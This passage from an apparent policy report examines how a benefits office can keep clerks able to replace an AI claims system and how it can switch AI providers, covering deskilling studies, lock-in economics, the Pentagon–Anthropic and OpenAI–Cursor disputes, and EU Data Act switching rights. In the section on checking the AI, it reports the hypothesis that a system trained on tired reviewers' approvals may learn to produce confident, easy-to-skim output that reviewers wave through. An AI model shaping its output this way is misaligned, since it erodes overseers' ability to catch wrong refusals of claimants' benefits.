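The centres also became busier during those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Their total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have hurried more, but Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long they spent looking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, Zhou (2025) considers this an important gap. She also suspects that differences between the two groups of patients still affect the result, despite the study's adjustment for age and sex.

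Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Busier clinics or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI, in which case lost skill would explain less of the fall.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after they stopped. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the tool and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The rate for less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the rise nearly disappeared when the analysis adjusted for differences between the doctors,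 some of whom did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady, though the doctors may have improved with time.

The Norwegian trial could have missed a modest decline. The tool also made no clear difference to the experienced doctors' results while they had it, so perhaps they never came to rely on it.

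The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may wear off once doctors stop using AI. Such a recovery would help the benefits office after a few weeks, but its clause requires it to make 3,000 urgent decisions on the first full working day.

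Neither study closely matches the office's situation. A doctor with a detection tool still performs the whole examination, whereas the AI system decides most claims from start to finish and may do so for years. The clerks therefore lose more practice than the doctors did. It is reasonable to expect their skills to decline, but these studies can't show by how much, so the office should test its own clerks.

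### When the only practice is checking the AI

The clerks see claims every day because they check the system's refusals. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell and Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Passi of the research institute Data & Society argue that this kind of work weakens the people who do it.

They first argue that an AI agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can check them, and keeps asking for approval. The person gets tired and takes shortcuts, such as trusting an answer because it reads fluently. She also does less of the task herself, so she gradually loses the knowledge needed to spot errors.

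Mitchell and colleagues add that this could become a feedback loop. If a developer trains the system on people's approvals, the system may learn to produce whatever a tired reviewer accepts, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. Suppose that late in the afternoon, the office's clerks approve nearly every refusal without reading it. The provider could take these approvals as evidence that the refusals were right and train the next version to refuse similar claims.

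This position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Some of its claims are better supported than others. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The evidence that skill fades over months of working with AI is much thinner, as the colonoscopy studies show. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility.

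They also answer the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as a long plan unfolds. The difference is real, but it doesn't prove that people will fail to adapt. Their reply to the idea that better explanations will solve the problem is more convincing. Explanations can be wrong, and noticing the errors takes the same judgement that people are losing.

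Even if Mitchell and colleagues are wrong about the harm, the office shouldn't count checking refusals as practice for the fallback. When a clerk checks a refusal, the system has already sorted the claim, gathered the evidence and proposed an answer. Once the system is withdrawn, she will have to do all of this herself.

### Ways to keep clerks in practice

| Remedy | What it is meant to preserve | Evidence that it works |
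|---|---|---|
| Scheduled manual work | The ability to decide a claim unaided | The reasoning is strong, but nobody knows how much practice is enough |
| Rotation between tasks | Attention, and also skill if some of the tasks are manual | Mitchell and colleagues recommend it but report no trial of its effect on skill |
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Independent judgement | Mitchell and colleagues cite research on people's reliance on AI in the moment, not on their skill a year later |
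| Simulators | The ability to handle rare situations | Researchers have tested them in aviation, with encouraging but mixed results |
| Reserve staff | The number of people available | Apparently untested as a backup for AI |

The most direct way to keep operators able to take over is to schedule manual work. Bainbridge suggested letting them control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Some might welcome this, since she knew of a plant where operators switched to manual control at night when no manager was there.

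In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the AI tool after it was introduced, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If they lost skill, even that much practice didn't prevent it. The fall may have had another cause, in which case the study is poor evidence about the effect of practice. The office therefore can't assume that one manual day a month will be enough.

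The office has enough clerks to do much more than that. On a normal day, the 1,000 claims that the system leaves to people take 20 clerks, and checking 900 refusals takes another 18. If the office has the 60 clerks its clause requires, about 20 are free to decide another 1,000 claims that would otherwise go to the AI system. If everyone took turns, each clerk would spend about a third of her time on these practice claims. This would add nothing to the salary bill, because the office needs those clerks for the fallback anyway. The practice claims should include every common type of urgent case, since the ones the system can't handle are probably not typical.

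The clerks could decide each of these claims before seeing the AI system's answer, and a colleague could settle any disagreement before the letter goes out. This would give the clerks the feedback that Bainbridge considered essential for learning and the office the independent comparison it needs to detect silent degradation. Some clerks may resent the procedure. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people tend to dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

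Simulated cases are better practice for rare events, such as a sudden change in the benefit rules. The office's simulator could be a set of past claims with known answers. Bainbridge thought even a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so she advised teaching general strategies instead of fixed responses.

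Casner and colleagues recommend computer-based simulators for keeping up mental skills. But in their study, pilots who said they had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others when the instruments failed, possibly because airlines rehearse the same few failures. The office should therefore keep changing its practice cases.

Reserve staff are the cheapest way to add people who can run the fallback. Paying 20 former clerks a full-time clerk's daily rate to work two days a month each would cost about €130,000 a year, roughly a ninth of the cost of 20 permanent clerks. But if called up, they would have to leave other jobs at a day's notice and stay for up to 60 working days, and two days a month may not be enough practice to keep them fast. They would be more useful for clearing a backlog in the third week than for meeting the service floor on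 the first day.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether people catch them. This could show that a clerk has stopped paying attention, but it wouldn't test whether she can decide a claim unaided. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The office should probably plant only a few errors and tell its clerks it is doing this.

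These methods prepare individual clerks. To find out whether the clerks, the software and the sorting form work together, the office needs a full exercise without the AI system.

### Skills the office can let go

People have given up many skills to machines and been better off. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation" and compare it to the use of calculators and autopilots. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each image for polyps may have more attention for examining hidden parts of the bowel. Van de Sande and colleagues think this becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing, faulty or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice without AI and separate audits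 of doctors' work with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied to this and other letters that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and that the next step is rigorous trials.

The office can use its clause to choose which skills to preserve. A skill is worth keeping if the service floor depends on it and clerks couldn't relearn it in the time allowed. Deciding an urgent housing claim meets both conditions. Writing a decision letter from scratch doesn't, because a standard template would do. The office can also let clerks forget how to handle rare types of non-urgent claim, because those claims may wait up to 60 working days while somebody relearns the rules.

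The objection is harder to answer if the AI system is more accurate than the clerks, because practising on real claims could then hurt claimants. Suppose the system is right 98% of the time and the clerks 95%. Deciding 1,000 claims a day by hand would produce 30 more wrong decisions a day. Comparing the clerk's answer with the system's before the letter goes out should catch most of these. If the system became so accurate that it was almost always right when the two disagreed, the clerks could practise on past claims instead, without putting claimants at risk.

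Even then, the office would still need 60 people who could decide the urgent claims if the provider went bankrupt or a court required human decisions.

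## Preserving the ability to leave an AI provider

Sixty practised clerks can answer the urgent claims while the AI system is unavailable, but 7,000 other claims will pile up every day until the office has a working system again. If the old provider has gone bankrupt or tripled its price, the office has to move to a new one. That could take weeks or most of a year, depending on how much of the office's work is built around the old provider's products.

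### What ties a customer to a provider

Suppose the benefits office would have to spend €2 million to change provider. Shared standards could reduce this switching cost. With a common interface, a program can send requests to any provider's model in the same way, and an open protocol such as the Model Context Protocol lets different agents use the same tools. The figures here are invented:

| What ties the office | What it must do to leave | Cost | Cost with shared standards |
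|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts tuned to one model | Reword them and test them on past claims | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| A fine-tuned model | Train another model on the same examples | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Stored memory | Convert it and check that the new system reads it correctly | €300,000 | €200,000 |
| Agents and tools | Reconnect each tool and retest each sequence of steps | €500,000 | €200,000 |
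| Volume discount | Pay full price while moving claims over gradually | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Staff habits | Learn the new system's typical mistakes | €200,000 | €200,000 |
| Total | | €2,000,000 | €1,600,000 |

Shared standards help most with connections, but they don't make two models behave alike. A prompt that works well with one model may cause another to refuse valid claims. The model behind a connection can also change without customers noticing. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December 2026. Customers' software would keep working, but the answers, speed and cost would change.

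A fine-tuned model usually stays on the provider's computers, so the office can take only the training examples it kept. Agents built with a provider's own tools are also hard to move. OpenAI scheduled its Agent Builder for retirement on 30 November 2026, so even customers who stayed had to rebuild what they had made with it.

A volume discount makes it expensive to keep a second provider in regular use. If an office sends its main provider 9,000 automated claims a day and gets 20% off for sending at least 8,000, moving 2,000 to a second provider means paying full price for the remaining 7,000.

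### What a provider can charge a customer who is tied

Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey the economics of switching costs. Once a customer is tied, its provider gains market power over it and can charge more than a new customer would pay. If leaving costs S and the customer plans to stay for n more years, then, ignoring discounting:

largest yearly overcharge = S / n

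If switching providers would cost a customer €2 million with four years remaining, the current provider can overcharge by up to €500,000 a year before the customer would save money by leaving. Shared standards would lower the switching cost to €1.6 million and the limit to €400,000 a year.

This assumes the provider raises its price only once. With three years left, leaving still costs €2 million, so the provider can overcharge by €667,000 that year, €1 million the next year and €2 million in the last. If the office treats every rise as the final one, it will pay about €4.2 million to avoid spending €2 million.

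But providers know that a tied customer is valuable, so they compete to win one. Farrell and Klemperer describe introductory offers and price wars in which firms give up money early to earn it back later. If two providers each expect to overcharge the office by €2 million, competition might push their initial discounts up to €2 million, which would leave the office no worse off overall. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that this kind of competition can adequately replace ordinary competition between compatible products, and can even be fiercer. High prices later therefore don't prove that a customer got a bad deal.

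Lock-in can still waste money. Suppose a rival starts offering the same work for €450,000 a year less. Switching would save the office €1.8 million over four years, but leaving costs €2 million, so it stays with the more expensive system. Shared standards would lower the cost of leaving enough for the office to move. The formula also leaves out the time a move takes. An office that can afford €2 million but needs nine months to switch still cannot help this week's claimants.

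### Customers who stay also have to change models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and announced in June 2026 that it would remove the model from the API on 11 December 2026. Customers who used it therefore had to change models even if they stayed with OpenAI. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) advises that most programs need only a new model name, though the replacements reject some settings the old models accepted. These changes get a program running again, but the customer still has to check the new model's answers.

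The price can change too. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much for the text a customer sends and two and a half times as much for the text the model returns. The replacement is more capable, and OpenAI also sells a model that costs less than GPT-5 mini did, so the increase isn't clear evidence that OpenAI is exploiting customers who can't easily leave.

These forced changes already require the office to run its past claims through the replacement model. With little extra work, it could run them through a rival's model in the same week and compare the results to find out how hard leaving would be.

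### Removing Claude from the US Defense Department

Two attempts to separate a customer from an AI provider attracted heavy press coverage in 2026. Both involved unusually powerful organisations, so they are a poor guide to what leaving would cost an ordinary customer.

On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. The department wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A California court sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation in September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

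Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting, describes why removing Claude was hard. The data company Palantir runs Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, and people familiar with the platform said Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had produced many of its prompts and workflows. Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of the software. Developers stood to lose agents they had made for searching large amounts of data. Some staff put off the change, and others went back to working by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor expected that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. An office that needs security or legal approval for new software should add certification to the benefits office's list of costs.

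The department finished sooner than that, confirming on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. This was just over seven months after the order and more than five weeks after the deadline. Its earlier agreements with other suppliers may have helped. By 1 May it had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

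Accounts of the move differ. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, as saying on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved, that Maven had moved months earlier, and that some users preferred the replacements. But sources told the BBC that the department was still using Claude a week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Michael had a reason to describe the move as smooth, and many of the BBC's sources were anonymous, so it is less clear how well the work went during the move than when the department stopped using Claude.

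Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of any dispute with Anthropic. The benefits office has simpler systems than the Pentagon but much less money and influence over suppliers, so it might need more or less than seven months.

### Cursor and OpenAI

The Defense Department chose to leave its provider. In the other case, the provider tried to leave its customer.

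Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose between models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. It doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service because, it said, other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract provided for, but would not supply it with new models during that time.

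Cursor had alternatives to OpenAI's models, which co-founder Michael Truell said handled about 5% of user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). Within hours of the announcement, Anthropic said it planned to provide more computing power for Claude in Cursor (The Star, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*, 2026).

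But the 5% is an average, and some programmers may have used OpenAI's models for everything. They could connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this would work only for chat and agent requests, not for autocomplete, background agents or automations. A firm that had automated its software checks in Cursor with an OpenAI model would have had to rebuild them, even though it had no part in the dispute.

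OpenAI did not go through with the cutoff. It extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the product, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement adds stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

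Before the reversal, the market research firm IDC (2026) argued that OpenAI's decision had turned access to models into a competitive weapon. The new agreement makes that claim look overstated, but for three months Cursor's customers had to plan for a loss of access that they could not prevent or negotiate.

### Whether providers should have to make leaving possible

A law could require AI providers to preserve their customers' ability to leave. One argument for such a law is that customers underestimate what leaving will cost. An office that accepts a €1 million discount without noticing that leaving will cost €2 million may end up €1 million worse off. Michael's regret about relying on one model suggests that even a very large buyer can misjudge this, but it is only one case. If customers only lack information, a lighter rule might be enough, such as requiring providers to tell customers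 before the sale what they can't take with them.

The argument from harm to others is stronger. Suppose a provider offers the office a €1.5 million discount on a contract with 30 days' notice and no right to export the system's memory. A well-informed director might accept, because the office gets the discount while claimants bear most of the harm if the provider leaves. Competition for the office's business won't fix this, since the claimants aren't the customer. This argument supports a duty only for services that other people depend on, since a shop that can't move its marketing chatbot mostly harms itself.

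The office should certainly have to keep its clerks' skills up, but the law should also put a duty on the provider, because only the provider can hand over the stored memory or keep an old model running. An opponent could reply that the law should put the whole duty on the office, which could then negotiate with providers for both. But a small office may not have the bargaining power to get either.

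Another objection is that close integration is useful. One US official told Vincent that they got as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems, where they couldn't build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one person's estimate, but it is a fair reason not to limit every product to features its rivals share. A duty to export prompts, memory and logs would still let providers integrate their products as closely as they like.

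Opponents can also point out that competition already makes switching easier, as Anthropic's offer to Cursor's users shows. But the old provider has much less reason to help customers switch than the rival that gains them. A rival might pay the office's moving costs, but it can't retrieve memory that the old provider won't release.

The objection about data deserves the most care because a claims agent's memory may include claimants' illnesses and bank details, and someone who stole an administrator's password could export all of it at once. The office could reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve each export, encrypting the files and having the old provider delete its copy after the move. Providers also have secrets to protect. OpenAI says Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. A duty to help customers leave shouldn't force a provider to hand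 over its model or to keep serving a customer that misuses it.

A narrow duty is still defensible despite these objections. For critical services, providers would have to give adequate notice, return the customer's own material in a usable form and keep the service running for a limited time during the move. Some laws already give cloud customers the right to switch providers, and the office can also write the terms it needs into its contract.

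### Contract terms for a workable exit

The office should first estimate how long a move would take. It might need one month to convert its data, three to reword and test the prompts, one to run the new system in shadow mode and one to move the claims over in stages. That adds up to six months, which is longer than the 60 days' notice Anthropic promises before retiring a model or the 76 days Cursor got.

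The provider should give at least six months' notice before it ends the service, retires the model or raises the price. The same period should apply if another company buys the provider or the office's software supplier. If the provider has to withdraw a model sooner for safety reasons, the clerks take over its work. When the office uses a model through another company's product, the contract should require that company to get the same notice from the model's provider.

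The contract should fix the price, or a formula for it, until the end of the notice period. Otherwise the provider can raise the price every year as the office has less time left.

The office should be able to export its prompts, training examples, stored memory, tool descriptions and decision logs in documented formats that other software can read. It should also have written permission to use past decisions to set up and test a successor, since providers may restrict what customers do with a model's outputs. Exports should happen every month, because a failing provider may have nobody left to carry one out at the end of the contract. Los Angeles schools launched a chatbot called Ed in March 2024, and by July its developer had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was off, according to IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?*.

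The provider should have people who know the system help the office move, for a set number of days and at a price agreed at the start. These people might explain what an entry in the memory means or why a prompt contains an odd exception. If the office waits until it is leaving to negotiate this help, it will have little bargaining power.

*Continued access.* The provider should keep the current version running unchanged throughout the notice period, and for another three months if the move is late. The office can then run both systems on the same claims, investigate where the results differ, and return to the old system if the new one fails.

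A small office may not get all of this alone, but several benefits offices could negotiate together. Even good terms can't bind a government. According to Harris and Cho, the United States reportedly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models on 12 June 2026 and lifted them on 30 June. Contractors can also lose a model because of a customer's dispute with the provider. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that US federal contractors that rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption.

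The six-month figure is also only an estimate until the office tries part of the move. Once a year, the office could load an export of its data into a second provider's system and run 400 past claims through it. If converting the data takes three months instead of one, the office needs a longer notice period or a simpler system.

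## Using data portability and cloud switching law

Some of the exit terms the benefits office wants are already law in the EU. The Data Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*) has applied since 12 September 2025. It gives cloud customers a right to move to another provider or to their own computers, and it binds any provider that serves customers in the EU, wherever the provider is based.

### Which AI services the Data Act covers

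The switching rules apply to "data processing services". These give customers network access to shared computing resources, which they can take up or release quickly with little help from the provider. The Act's introductory text describes three common types: infrastructure such as rented servers, platforms for building and running software, and finished software.

A claims system the office uses over the internet is most likely a software service. A model the office reaches through an API probably qualifies too, because many customers share the same computers and use them on demand. But the definition was written with cloud computing in mind, so a provider could dispute this. A model the office runs on its own servers isn't a service, and the office doesn't need anyone's permission to move it.

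The switching rules have two exceptions. If the provider built most of the main features specially for the office and doesn't sell the service widely, it may charge for switching and doesn't have to follow shared technical standards, but it must still meet the time limits and hand over the data. None of the switching rules apply to a test version supplied for a limited period, so an office that gradually starts using a pilot for daily work may have no right to an orderly exit. Before the office signs, the provider must tell it which duties don't apply.

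### How a switch would run

Suppose the office tells its provider on 1 March that it wants to leave. The contract may require at most two months' notice, so the notice period ends no later than 1 May. The provider then has up to 30 days to complete the move. During that time it must give reasonable assistance, keep the data secure and take due care to keep the service running.

That is three months in total, and the office estimated that it would need six. But the customer may extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. The office could therefore keep the old system until the end of August while paying the normal fees. It would then have at least another 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider erased it.

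The provider can also ask for more time if 30 days is technically unfeasible. It has to explain why within 14 working days of the request, and the transition can't exceed seven months.

These rights help an office that has decided to leave its provider. They don't set a minimum notice period for a provider that ends a contract or retires a model, as happened to Cursor and to users of GPT-4o. The office still needs a contract clause requiring six months' notice, and monthly exports in case the provider goes bankrupt.

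### Charges that end in January 2027 and costs that remain

From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge customers for switching. Until then, they may charge only what the switch costs them. The best-known charge is for data egress, the transfer of a customer's data out of the provider's system.

Ending this charge helps a company that stores huge amounts of video, but it hardly helps the benefits office, which receives about 2.5 million claims a year. If each claim's file is 2 megabytes and the provider charges €0.08 a gigabyte, moving a year's files costs €400. The €2 million the office expected to spend on leaving included no switching charges, so the ban wouldn't reduce it.

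A provider may still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. Suppose the office signs for three years at €3 million a year and leaves after one. A penalty of half the remaining fees would cost it €3 million, more than all its other switching costs combined. The Act's introductory text refers to "proportionate" penalties, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act doesn't make clear which penalties are allowed, so the office should agree on a figure with the provider before it signs.

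Unlike with switching, providers may still charge for egress when a customer runs two of them side by side, but only at cost. The office's files are so small that this shouldn't discourage it from keeping a second provider in regular use.

### Stronger duties for infrastructure than for software

A company that moves from one rented server to another usually wants its programs to run as they did before. The Act requires a provider of basic infrastructure to take all reasonable measures to help the customer achieve this, which it calls "functional equivalence". The new service should produce a materially comparable result from the same input, at least for the features both services offer.

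For the benefits office, functional equivalence would mean that the new system decided the same claims in much the same way, which is what the office needs. But the functional equivalence duty covers only infrastructure services. Providers of platforms and software have to offer free, open interfaces through which customers can move their data. They must also comply with any shared standards that the EU adopts for their type of service, after a delay of at least 12 months. Where there is no such standard, they must export the data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format. The office can therefore demand its data, but it has to check for itself whether another model refuses valid disability claims.

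The stronger duty would be hard to extend to AI models. The old provider can't see inside its rival's system, and two models may give different answers on a difficult claim without either being faulty. It is more realistic to demand good records of past decisions, which the office can use to test the new model.

### What the benefits office could take with it

A departing customer has a right to two kinds of material. "Exportable data" covers the customer's inputs to the service and the service's outputs, including metadata and anything the customer's use helped generate. It excludes material protected as the intellectual property or trade secrets of the provider or a third party. "Digital assets" are items, such as applications and settings, that the customer has a right to use independently of its contract with the provider.

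The definitions don't mention prompts, embeddings or fine-tuned models, so the answers below apply the general wording to the office's system. A court might read that wording differently.

| Item | Does the office have a right to it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Claim records | Yes | The office supplied the files, and the decisions are output |
| Prompts | Yes for those the office wrote; unclear for the provider's | The provider may claim its own prompts as trade secrets |
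| Conversation logs | Yes for messages, answers and their dates; unclear for any hidden reasoning | The provider may argue that the reasoning reveals how its model works |
| Embeddings | Unclear, but probably yes | The office's use generates them, but with the provider's model |
| Fine-tuned model | Yes for the training examples; unclear for the model | The result combines the office's data with the provider's weights |
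| Agent memory | Yes for facts about claims; unclear for indexes and rankings | Some of the structure may belong to the provider's software |
| The provider's own model weights | No | The Act protects the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property |

The office needs a right to the original documents far more than a right to the embeddings. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text, and the system uses them to search for past decisions with a similar meaning. Another provider's model will generally use different numbers for the same text, so the new system would have to recalculate them from the documents.

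The fine-tuned model is the item most open to dispute. Fine-tuning uses the office's examples to adjust the provider's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The office can argue that it helped to generate the result, and the provider can reply that handing it over would disclose a trade secret. Sometimes the changes are stored in a small separate file, but that file works only with the original model. The office would have a much better case if the provider had fine-tuned an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download under a licence. The provider would have little left to keep secret, and the office could run the original model elsewhere. Choosing an open-weight model at the start may therefore protect the office better than any legal argument.

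In an agent's memory, an entry recording that a landlord confirmed the rent on 3 May comes from the office's own work, but a score that the software uses to decide which entry to look up first may not. Providers may withhold data about how their service works internally if exporting it risks revealing trade secrets, as long as withholding it doesn't impede or delay the switch. If the new system can't interpret the memory without the withheld data, the office has a strong claim to that data.

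The office can address these questions before it signs a contract instead of leaving them for a court. The contract must include an exhaustive list of the data and assets the customer can take, and a list of the internal data the provider will hold back. The office can go through the seven items with each bidder and compare their answers before choosing a provider. Where relevant, providers must also give information about services that are very complex, costly or impossible to switch from.

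National authorities enforce these rules, and some countries were slow to prepare. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), Germany's parliament had adopted its implementing law by late April 2026, more than seven months after the Act began to apply.

### Changes proposed in the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed amendments to the Data Act on 19 November 2025. They are in the data part of the Digital Omnibus, and a separate part has already postponed duties under the AI Act. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Talks can begin once the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by late November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The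 original switching rules therefore remain in force.

The main changes to switching would affect older contracts. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a compromise text under discussion in the Council, with two exemptions for contracts signed on or before 12 September 2025. One covers services whose features the provider has mostly adapted to a particular customer. The other covers small and medium-sized providers and somewhat larger ones known as small mid-caps. Neither exemption applies to infrastructure services, and the limits on switching charges would stay. The text would also confirm that providers may charge early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts.

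If the benefits office bought a heavily adapted system from a small company in 2024, it could lose most of its switching rights until the contract expired. Small providers have fewer staff to spare for compliance, but they may also be more likely to fail, so this exemption would remove protection from some of the customers who most need it.

Some governments want to go further. Austria argued in October that the duties should target infrastructure, with adjustments or exemptions for platforms and software, especially for tailored services and existing contracts (OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026)). Most AI services would probably qualify for these adjustments or exemptions. By contrast, a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament (2026) accepts that small providers need relief but warns that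 broad exemptions risk weakening portability and splitting the rules into several regimes.

The proposed package includes standard clauses for cloud contracts, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. A small office with little bargaining power could ask a provider to accept these clauses instead of drafting its own.

### Other laws that might help

The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, contains an older right to data portability. Article 20 lets a person obtain the personal data she has provided to an organisation, in a machine-readable format, and pass it to another. It would be of almost no use here. The benefits office can't use it to recover a whole system's data, because the right belongs to individuals. A claimant probably couldn't use it against the office either, because it covers only data processed on the basis of consent or a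 contract and excludes tasks carried out under official authority. Someone with a private chatbot account, however, could use it to ask for her conversations.

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires very large platforms that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers" to provide effective data portability. They also may not restrict users from switching between services that run on the platform. The law can cover cloud computing, and in November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should be gatekeepers for cloud, aiming to finish within about 12 months. A designation would bind only those two companies' cloud services. It would help the benefits office if its AI system ran on one of them, but not if the difficulty lay in a smaller supplier's software.

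In July 2025, a UK Competition and Markets Authority inquiry into cloud services found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. It recommended that the authority investigate whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status". That status would allow the authority to impose rules on each company, for example on egress fees or on how well its services work with those of rivals. The recommendation did not create any right to switch.

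The United States has approached the problem through federal purchasing rules. Memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, directs federal agencies to guard against lock-in when they buy AI. Its protections include knowledge transfer from the vendor, portability of data and models, clear licensing rights and transparent prices. The memorandum is closer to the benefits office's list than the Data Act is, because it was written for AI and mentions models as well as data. But its protections depend on what each agency gets into its contracts, and private companies and town councils can't rely on them. It also excludes national security systems, so it would have done little for the Defense Department's classified work with Claude.

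### What earlier portability rules achieved

The GDPR's right to data portability has been in force since 2018. Wong and Henderson tested it in *The right to data portability in practice* (2019) by making 230 requests to a wide range of organisations. They received files in many formats, some of which didn't meet the law's requirements, and some organisations confused portability with other data rights.

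A person who exports their data from one service still needs another service that can import it. *Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis et al., 2021) examined how 182 online services let users export and import data. Syrmoudis and colleagues concluded that the promise of easy transfer was far from fulfilled. The biggest services exported more data and offered more ways to import it than their smaller competitors did, the opposite of what one would expect if large firms were withholding data to keep customers. The researchers attribute this to the lack of infrastructure for direct transfers. A dominant firm risks little by letting people download their data when few of them can move it elsewhere in practice.

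Phone number portability has been more successful. American mobile customers gained the right to keep their number when changing company in November 2003. Park (2011) estimates in *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* that within seven months average prices had fallen by 6.8% for plans with the most minutes, 4.8% for medium plans and 1.0% for plans with the fewest. Heavy users gained most, including those who never switched. Transfer speed also seems to matter. Lyons (2006) compared countries in *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* and found lower prices and more switching where customers could move their number within five days, but not where it took longer.

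A phone number is unusually easy to move because it works the same way on every network, and the customer doesn't have to test whether her friends can still reach her. The benefits office's prompts and agent memory are much more like the files in the GDPR studies, since a successor system may not be able to use them without months of work. Portability rules for AI will probably lower prices a little for customers who could credibly leave, and do less for those whose work is built around one model. But business customers have more money at stake than someone downloading her social media posts, and they can hire people to do the conversion, so the GDPR's record may understate how much portability rules would help them.

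### What switching rights cannot restore

Suppose the old provider exports every file on time, the new system passes its tests, and by September the new system is deciding 9,000 claims a day. The office has escaped a bad contract, but it still has only 40 clerks and depends on the new system as completely as it did on the old one.

The Data Act defines switching as a move to another service or to the customer's own computers. An office that wanted to return to human decisions could use the Act to bring its records back to its own servers. But a clerk can't work from a machine-readable export of an agent's memory, so the office would still need the searchable database and handover notes it planned for its clerks. The American memorandum's "knowledge transfer" comes closest to restoring staff skills, although a vendor is more likely to teach staff how its system works than how to decide a housing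 claim.

The legal time limits are also too long for the office's clause. The clause requires the office to reach its service floor by the first full working day, while the law allows up to two months' notice and then 30 days for the switch. A second provider could help on the first day only if it were already connected and tested, and it couldn't help at all if a court required human decisions.

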